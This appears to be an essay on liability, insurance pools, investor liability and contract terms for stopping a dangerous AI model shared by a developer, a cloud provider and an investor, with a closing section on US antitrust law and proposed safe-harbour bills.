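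Governments could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out companies with few assets when it would be better to let them in. A developer with $50 billion might easily afford $3 billion a year for the harm it causes on average, but a rule requiring $300 billion would exclude it. That would leave frontier AI to a handful of technology giants, which may not be safer.

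### A nuclear-style pool

American nuclear law offers a way to raise more money than one insurer can provide. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, all of these operators must contribute, up to a limit for each reactor. The operators' liability ends at the combined total, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims. The insurance also covers suppliers that might be liable, so victims do not have to work out which company to blame.

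Shipowners share large losses in layers without a similar government promise. For 2026/27, according to Skuld's *Renewal Update II, Policy year 2026/27* (2025), shipowners' mutual insurers share the part of a claim between $10 million and $100 million through a pool. Outside cover adds $2.25 billion above that, and a further layer adds $1 billion, for a total of $3.35 billion. This is more than OPOL and the US spill fund's limit combined, but only about 1% of the catastrophe in the example.

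Suppose Developer and four other AI developers each buy $1 billion of insurance and promise to pay up to $20 billion after an accident at any of the five. After Developer's $300 billion catastrophe, its insurer would pay $1 billion and the pool would pay $100 billion, leaving $199 billion for the government if it chose to pay the rest. If liability ended there, as it does for reactor operators, Developer would pay only $20 billion and keep its other $80 billion. It would be better off than without the pool, while taxpayers would pay almost two-thirds of the loss. An AI pool should therefore require the responsible developer to use its own remaining assets before the government pays anything, which would reduce the government's share to $119 billion.

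Pooling gives developers a reason to watch one another, because each would pay for the others' accidents. Pooling is harder with five developers than with dozens of reactors. The developers also compete, so they may refuse to share safety problems or use the pool's rules to keep out a rival. A catastrophe at one developer might also frighten investors and customers away from all five just when they had to pay into the pool.

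More companies could contribute to a compensation fund. The international fund for tanker spills pays victims who cannot get full compensation under the treaty that makes shipowners liable. It collects money from anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, according to IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). The closest equivalents in AI would be large buyers of computing or AI services. But building up the money in advance would be slow. A 2% levy on $200 billion of annual sales would raise $4 billion a year and, without interest, take 75 years to reach $300 billion.

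### Making investors pay

Investors could pay losses that bankrupt the developer. Shavell argues that extending liability to a connected company reduces risk if that company has its own assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Pommey studies how a regulator should divide penalties between a party doing the work and the party directing it. The division does not matter if both can pay, because they can adjust their contract. But if the party doing the work might run out of money, Pommey concludes that the regulator should put the whole penalty on the party directing it.

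How that applies to AI depends on which partner directs the other. A controlling shareholder that sets the release schedule is a good candidate for liability. Amazon and Google are weaker candidates, because their shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary voting rights.

Lawmakers could also make each shareholder pay a proportionate share of any claims the company could not pay. If Developer were a company with $200 billion of unpaid claims, an investor with 14.6% of its shares would owe $29.2 billion. This would make investors account for catastrophic risks when they valued a developer. It could also ruin small savers and make claims expensive to collect, but limiting the rule to holdings above, say, 5% would avoid much of this.

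Investors could escape liability by lending money instead of buying shares, as long as lenders remained exempt. Making lenders liable too might not solve the problem, because they would charge higher interest, which would leave the developer with less money to lose and so less reason to be careful. Liability for investors is probably most useful when it applies to those with a real say over the model, whether through shares, loans or a service contract.

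### Public money without careless developers

A government might pay much of a $300 billion loss even if no law required it to, because it could hardly leave hospitals closed and families without help. Developers and their investors may count on that. Announcing a public backstop in advance would get money to victims faster, but if developers paid nothing for the backstop, they would have even less reason to worry about losses greater than their own assets.

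The usual answer is for the government to charge for its backstop according to risk. Suppose it covers the $200 billion that Developer could not pay, and a precaution would cut the annual chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would save society an average of $1.5 billion a year. It would reduce Developer's own expected loss by $0.5 billion and lower a fair premium from $2 billion to $1 billion. Developer would therefore save the full $1.5 billion, so it would take any such precaution costing less than that. With a flat premium, it would spend at most $0.5 billion.

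No one can confidently distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance, but a premium based on a rough estimate of risk would still be better than a flat one. If the premium fell by only half as much as it should, Developer would spend up to $1 billion. The government could base discounts on things it can check, such as outside evaluations, protection of the weights and the ability to suspend a model on every channel. Developers would have an incentive to choose precautions that earn discounts over more effective ones, so the government would need to revise the list often.

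Governments can also require precautions directly, as they do offshore. Shavell supports this because its effect does not depend on a company's wealth. However, regulators must know which precautions to require, and a company that complies still does not pay for the harm that remains. Criminal penalties could influence managers who have little to fear from their company's bankruptcy.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages after smaller accidents to charge developers for the risk of catastrophes too large for them to pay for. Suppose careless conduct carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $300 billion loss. The expected harm from the $200 billion that Developer could not pay is $20 million. If the same conduct causes a small accident 10% of the time, a court could charge Developer that $20 million on average by awarding punitive damages of $200 million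 for each small accident.

An incident like OpenAI's breach of the Medicare website could then matter financially even if it did little damage. But American courts usually reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the small accident cost $10 million, Weil's approach would require twenty times that amount. Legislators would probably have to change the law to allow this.

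Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and some of those harms would be too large for any of these schemes to cover. If a model killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim compensation or pay it. Premiums and punitive damages could still discourage a developer from taking such a risk, because it would pay them beforehand.

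## One dangerous model under three contracts

Suppose Developer, Cloud and Investor have released a model, and Cloud's researchers then run a new test and find a flaw that Developer's engineers need twenty days to fix. The result suggests a 5% chance that criminals will use the model to cause a $50 billion disaster in that time. Taking the model offline until it is fixed would cost $30 million a day in lost sales, or $600 million in total. Assume that taking it offline would remove the danger completely, that the fix would work, and that every partner could pay its share of a disaster.

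The expected loss is 5% of $50 billion, or $2.5 billion. The partners as a group should stop if the chance of a $50 billion loss is above 1.2%, so they should stop here. Cloud and Investor want to stop. Developer does not, because it thinks the test overstates the danger and puts the chance at 0.5%, which would make the expected loss $250 million.

If Cloud is right and the danger is the same every day, each day the model stays online carries an expected loss of $125 million. How quickly the decision is made therefore matters almost as much as who makes it.

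### A contract like today's deals

The first contract is based on public information about AI partnerships in 2026. Developer decides whether the model runs, Cloud can suspend only the channel it operates, and the partners do not share losses.

Cloud could probably close its own channel within hours. If a quarter of the model's users, including a quarter of the criminals, were on that channel, closing it would cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 3.75%. But the criminals could move to another channel, so Cloud might lose its fees and face a claim for breach of contract while barely reducing the risk.

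Only Developer can stop the whole model. If it changed its mind, stopping the model might take about four hours, as it did for Anthropic in June 2026. Developers sometimes slow down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That was probably an easier decision than Developer's, because pausing training doesn't withdraw a product customers already pay for. If Developer refuses, Cloud can still warn the government, as Amazon did about Claude Fable 5.

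If the disaster happens, Developer could owe victims the full $50 billion. Investor would lose at most its stake, and Cloud would pay only if a court held it liable for its own conduct. Gross negligence would change little between the partners, since they never agreed to share the loss, but it could expose Developer to punitive damages and remove the caps on its business customers' claims.

Developer has good reason to be careful under this contract, because it could bear the whole loss. It still keeps the model running because it believes its own estimate, and the decision depends on that estimate alone.

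### The oil contract

The second contract copies a joint operating agreement in which decisions need 65% of the vote. Cloud and Investor hold only 40% between them, so they cannot order a stop. Developer's 60% is also too little to pass a decision alone, but Developer does not need a vote to keep the model running, because it runs unless the partners vote to stop it.

Even if Cloud could win a vote, it might come too late. The AIPN form requires fifteen days' notice for a committee meeting, and the expected loss from waiting that long would be about $1.9 billion, although a written vote might be faster. Cloud would also lose the power it has under today's deals to switch off the machines itself. Developer would be the only operator, so Cloud would probably break the contract by doing so.

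Sharing the cost of the stop does not change Developer's decision, because its share of the losses from a disaster falls by the same proportion. It would still stop only if it believed the chance of disaster was above 1.2%.

After an ordinary mistake, Developer would pay $30 billion, Cloud $12.5 billion and Investor $7.5 billion. Cloud and Investor would together pay $20 billion for a disaster they had tried to prevent. If they could prove gross negligence, and the contract did not exclude harm to the public, Developer would have to pay the full $50 billion.

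Gross negligence would be hard to prove under the first AIPN form, whose definition Murphy describes as "operator-oriented". The definition covers reckless disregard of harm that the operator knew about or should have known about, but excludes "any error of judgment" made in good faith while using its powers. Developer read the test, honestly disagreed with it and kept the model running, which sounds very much like an error of judgment. Murphy suggests deleting the good-faith exception as a fair compromise. AI partners should probably delete it, because managers who sincerely think the risk is small may make the most dangerous decisions.

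### A redesigned contract

The third contract has five main terms:

1. Any partner can stop the model on every channel by sending a written notice that describes the danger and the test that found it. Every company running the model must switch it off within two hours.
2. The model can restart only if an independent expert finds less than a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 billion or more, and two of the three partners then vote for a restart. Each partner has one vote. The expert reports within three days but can take up to seventeen more if the first results are worrying.
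3. Nobody may release or run the model at sole risk while the chance is 1% or higher.
4. The partners share the cost of a stop in proportion to their interests, unless the partner that ordered it acted in bad faith.
5. If the partners restart the model and the same danger then causes a disaster, anyone who voted against the restart pays half its normal share. Those who voted for it pay the rest.

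Cloud sends its notice, and the model is offline two hours later. The expected loss over those two hours is about $10 million. If the expert agrees with Cloud, the model stays offline until the engineers fix it. The stop costs Developer $360 million, Cloud $150 million and Investor $90 million. Developer gives up control over when the model runs, but its partners pay $240 million that it would have to pay under today's deals.

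A disaster can still happen if the expert is wrong. Suppose the expert clears the model after three days, Investor changes its mind, and only Cloud votes against a restart. If the restarted model then caused a $50 billion loss, Cloud would pay $6.25 billion, Developer would pay $35 billion, and Investor would pay $8.75 billion. If Developer had been grossly negligent, perhaps by hiding a test result from the expert, it would pay the full $50 billion.

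The larger shares make partners slightly more cautious about restarting. Staying offline for the other seventeen days would cost $510 million, so the group should restart if the chance of a disaster in that time is below 1.02%. Developer and Investor, which pay more if they vote to restart, would vote yes only if the chance were below about 0.87%. If a partner that voted no paid nothing, each would be tempted to vote no and leave the risk to the others.

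| | Today's pattern | Oil contract | Redesigned contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the whole model | Developer | Developer with either partner | Any partner |
| What happens here | Cloud can close only its own channel | The model keeps running | The model stops everywhere |
| Speed | Hours, for Cloud's channel | Fifteen days to a meeting, where the vote fails | Two hours |
| Who pays for a 20-day stop | Developer | All three, by interest | All three, by interest, unless in bad faith |
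| Disaster after an ordinary mistake | Developer, up to $50 billion | Developer $30 billion, Cloud $12.5 billion, Investor $7.5 billion | Developer $35 billion, Cloud $6.25 billion, Investor $8.75 billion |
| Disaster after Developer's gross negligence | Developer, up to $50 billion, plus any punitive damages | Developer $50 billion, if its partners can prove it | Developer $50 billion |

The disaster figures for the redesigned contract assume that the expert wrongly cleared the model and Cloud voted against restarting.

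No published contract appears to combine these terms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses what is probably the closest proposal, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme. Under that scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses some of its work and notifies other developers, which then pause related work. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Unlike the redesigned contract, which covers one model that its partners sell together, the scheme covers separate models from competing developers.

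### A rival with a stop button

Cloud may also sell a model of its own. Suppose it picks up 40% of the sales the partnership loses during a stop. If we count sales as profit for simplicity, Cloud would gain $12 million a day and lose $7.5 million, its 25% share of the lost sales. It would come out ahead whenever it picked up more than a quarter of the lost sales. If Cloud invented a danger and the expert cleared the partnership's model after three days, Cloud would still be $13.5 million better off.

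The contract could require a partner that stops the model in bad faith to pay the whole cost. For a three-day stop, Cloud would then pay $90 million instead of its usual $22.5 million. The risk of paying the extra $67.5 million would outweigh Cloud's gain if Cloud thought the others had more than a 20% chance of proving bad faith.

Bad faith could be difficult to prove, because Cloud could almost always find some real flaw to complain about. It would help to use a test that the expert can repeat, and to run it on Cloud's own model too. If Cloud kept selling a model with the same flaw, the contract could presume bad faith unless Cloud showed otherwise.

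The penalty should not apply to honest mistakes. A three-day false alarm costs the partners $90 million, while stopping for a real danger saves them an average of $1.9 billion after subtracting the cost of the stop. The right to stop is therefore worth having if at least one alarm in 22 is real.

A partner that tests a competitor's model also learns the model's weaknesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on a summary of other reporting, describes a plan for the two companies to test each other's models. The plan reached the contract stage, but the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan points out that a tester could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The partners could avoid much of this risk by having the independent expert run the most sensitive tests and give Cloud only the results.

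Ehsan also quotes Elon Musk's remark that liability "would be enormous" for a company that released a model after a rival's warning. Cloud's notice would be such a warning, so Developer might try to limit what Cloud can test. A contract can guarantee Cloud's access, but Developer may still not want the evidence that testing produces.

### Holding out for money

If Cloud opposes a restart after the expert has cleared the model, Investor has the deciding vote. Each extra day offline costs Developer $18 million and Investor only $4.5 million. Developer might therefore pay Investor $50 million for its vote rather than wait another three days.

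The contract could require a partner that votes no after the expert's finding to give a reason the expert has not already considered. If it gave none, its vote would count as a yes after two days. The contract could also ban payments for votes, including payments from a developer seeking a premature restart. However, partners do so much other business together that they could disguise a payment as a discount on computing. Contract wording can't reliably prevent this, although the larger share of later losses would at least make selling a vote for a dangerous restart more expensive.

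The partners would also argue over whom to appoint as the expert, so they should name one, and a deputy, before the release, when nobody yet knows which partner a particular finding would help. Even then, the contract can't guarantee that the expert will be right.

### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids unreasonable restraints on trade. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that courts generally condemn certain agreements outright, including direct limits on price or output, but that competitors can lawfully cooperate in other ways. A safety motive may not excuse a restraint. When engineers argued that price competition between them was unsafe, the US Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws.

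The redesigned contract is probably easier to defend, because it restricts one model that the partners sell together and leaves them free to compete with all their other models. Some additions would be riskier. Requiring Cloud to withdraw its own model whenever it stopped Developer's would restrict a competing product as well. A ban on selling Cloud's model to Developer's customers during a stop would remove the motive for abuse, but it could look like an agreement to divide up customers and would leave those customers with fewer alternatives. It is safer to let Cloud decide what to do with its own model and treat that decision only as evidence of good or bad faith.

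Agreements about the pace of the whole industry are much more exposed to legal challenge. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in California, arguing that a coordinated slowdown was illegal and would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Subscribers who lost access under the redesigned contract might make a similar claim, but about a single product.

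Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman thought companies could begin without one, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking in a personal capacity, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the administration held a similar view.

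Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have nonetheless proposed an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect agreements to delay or limit a model's release or use to reduce certain serious risks, including help with biological or cyber weapons and damage to critical infrastructure. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) called it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor".

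The bill would only partly fit the redesigned contract. Companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the proposed restriction before acting. A notice sent when the partners signed their contract would probably be too general, but they could prepare a form in advance and send it minutes before a stop. They would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That would be harder for Cloud if it sold a rival model, which is another reason to have an independent expert repeat its test.

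A similar House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require notice to the FTC as well. The companies would lose their protection if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition, so partners could follow the procedure correctly and still not know whether they were protected. The Senate bill expressly covers agreements to delay, and the House text also covers exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating a delay.

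Neither proposal appears to have become law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Schiff and Banks also submitted an amendment to the bill. The Congressional Record lists the amendment as lying on the table, meaning that the Senate could take it up later. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, but such an accord does not by itself create an antitrust exemption.

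The partners might do better to seek official advice before they sign. In December 2024 the FTC and the US Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include clear safe harbours for AI safety work.

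Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also argues that existing routes leave companies more room than the debate suggests. A business review letter would suit the redesigned contract well because the partners could ask for it months before any emergency, but it would not protect them from a subscriber's lawsuit.

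Partners that operate in Europe would need separate advice. *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) commits the European, British and American authorities to fair, open and competitive markets. According to Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI*, the European and British authorities have reviewed several AI partnerships as possible mergers and cleared them all without conditions. Those decisions would not necessarily cover a new clause that gave a cloud company power over a developer's main product.

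### Fast attacks and copied weights

Two hours may be too slow, because a group of AI agents could do most of its damage in minutes, before anyone had written a notice. The partners could agree on warning signs that trigger an automatic shutdown, such as a sudden rise in attempts to break into hospital computers. An hour offline costs $1.25 million, so they could afford a fair number of false alarms. But an automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the warning sign and the monitoring system detects it, so no contract wording can stop an attack that nobody notices.

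A stop can also hurt defenders, such as hospitals using the same model to find and repair the weaknesses that criminals want to exploit. Under the Senate bill, the attorney general could ask a court to block a stop likely to increase the overall risk. To protect defenders, the partners' contract could let the expert approve continued access for a short list of trusted security teams.

Copied weights are a more basic problem. If criminals have stolen them, or Developer has published them, criminals can keep running the model after all three partners have switched it off, so the assumption that a stop removes the danger would be false. A $600 million stop is worthwhile only if it removes at least 24% of the original danger. If criminals would probably use a stolen copy anyway, the partners might do better to keep the model online and spend the money on helping hospitals defend themselves.

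A contract can limit how many companies hold the weights and require each of them to report a theft immediately, but it cannot recover a stolen copy.
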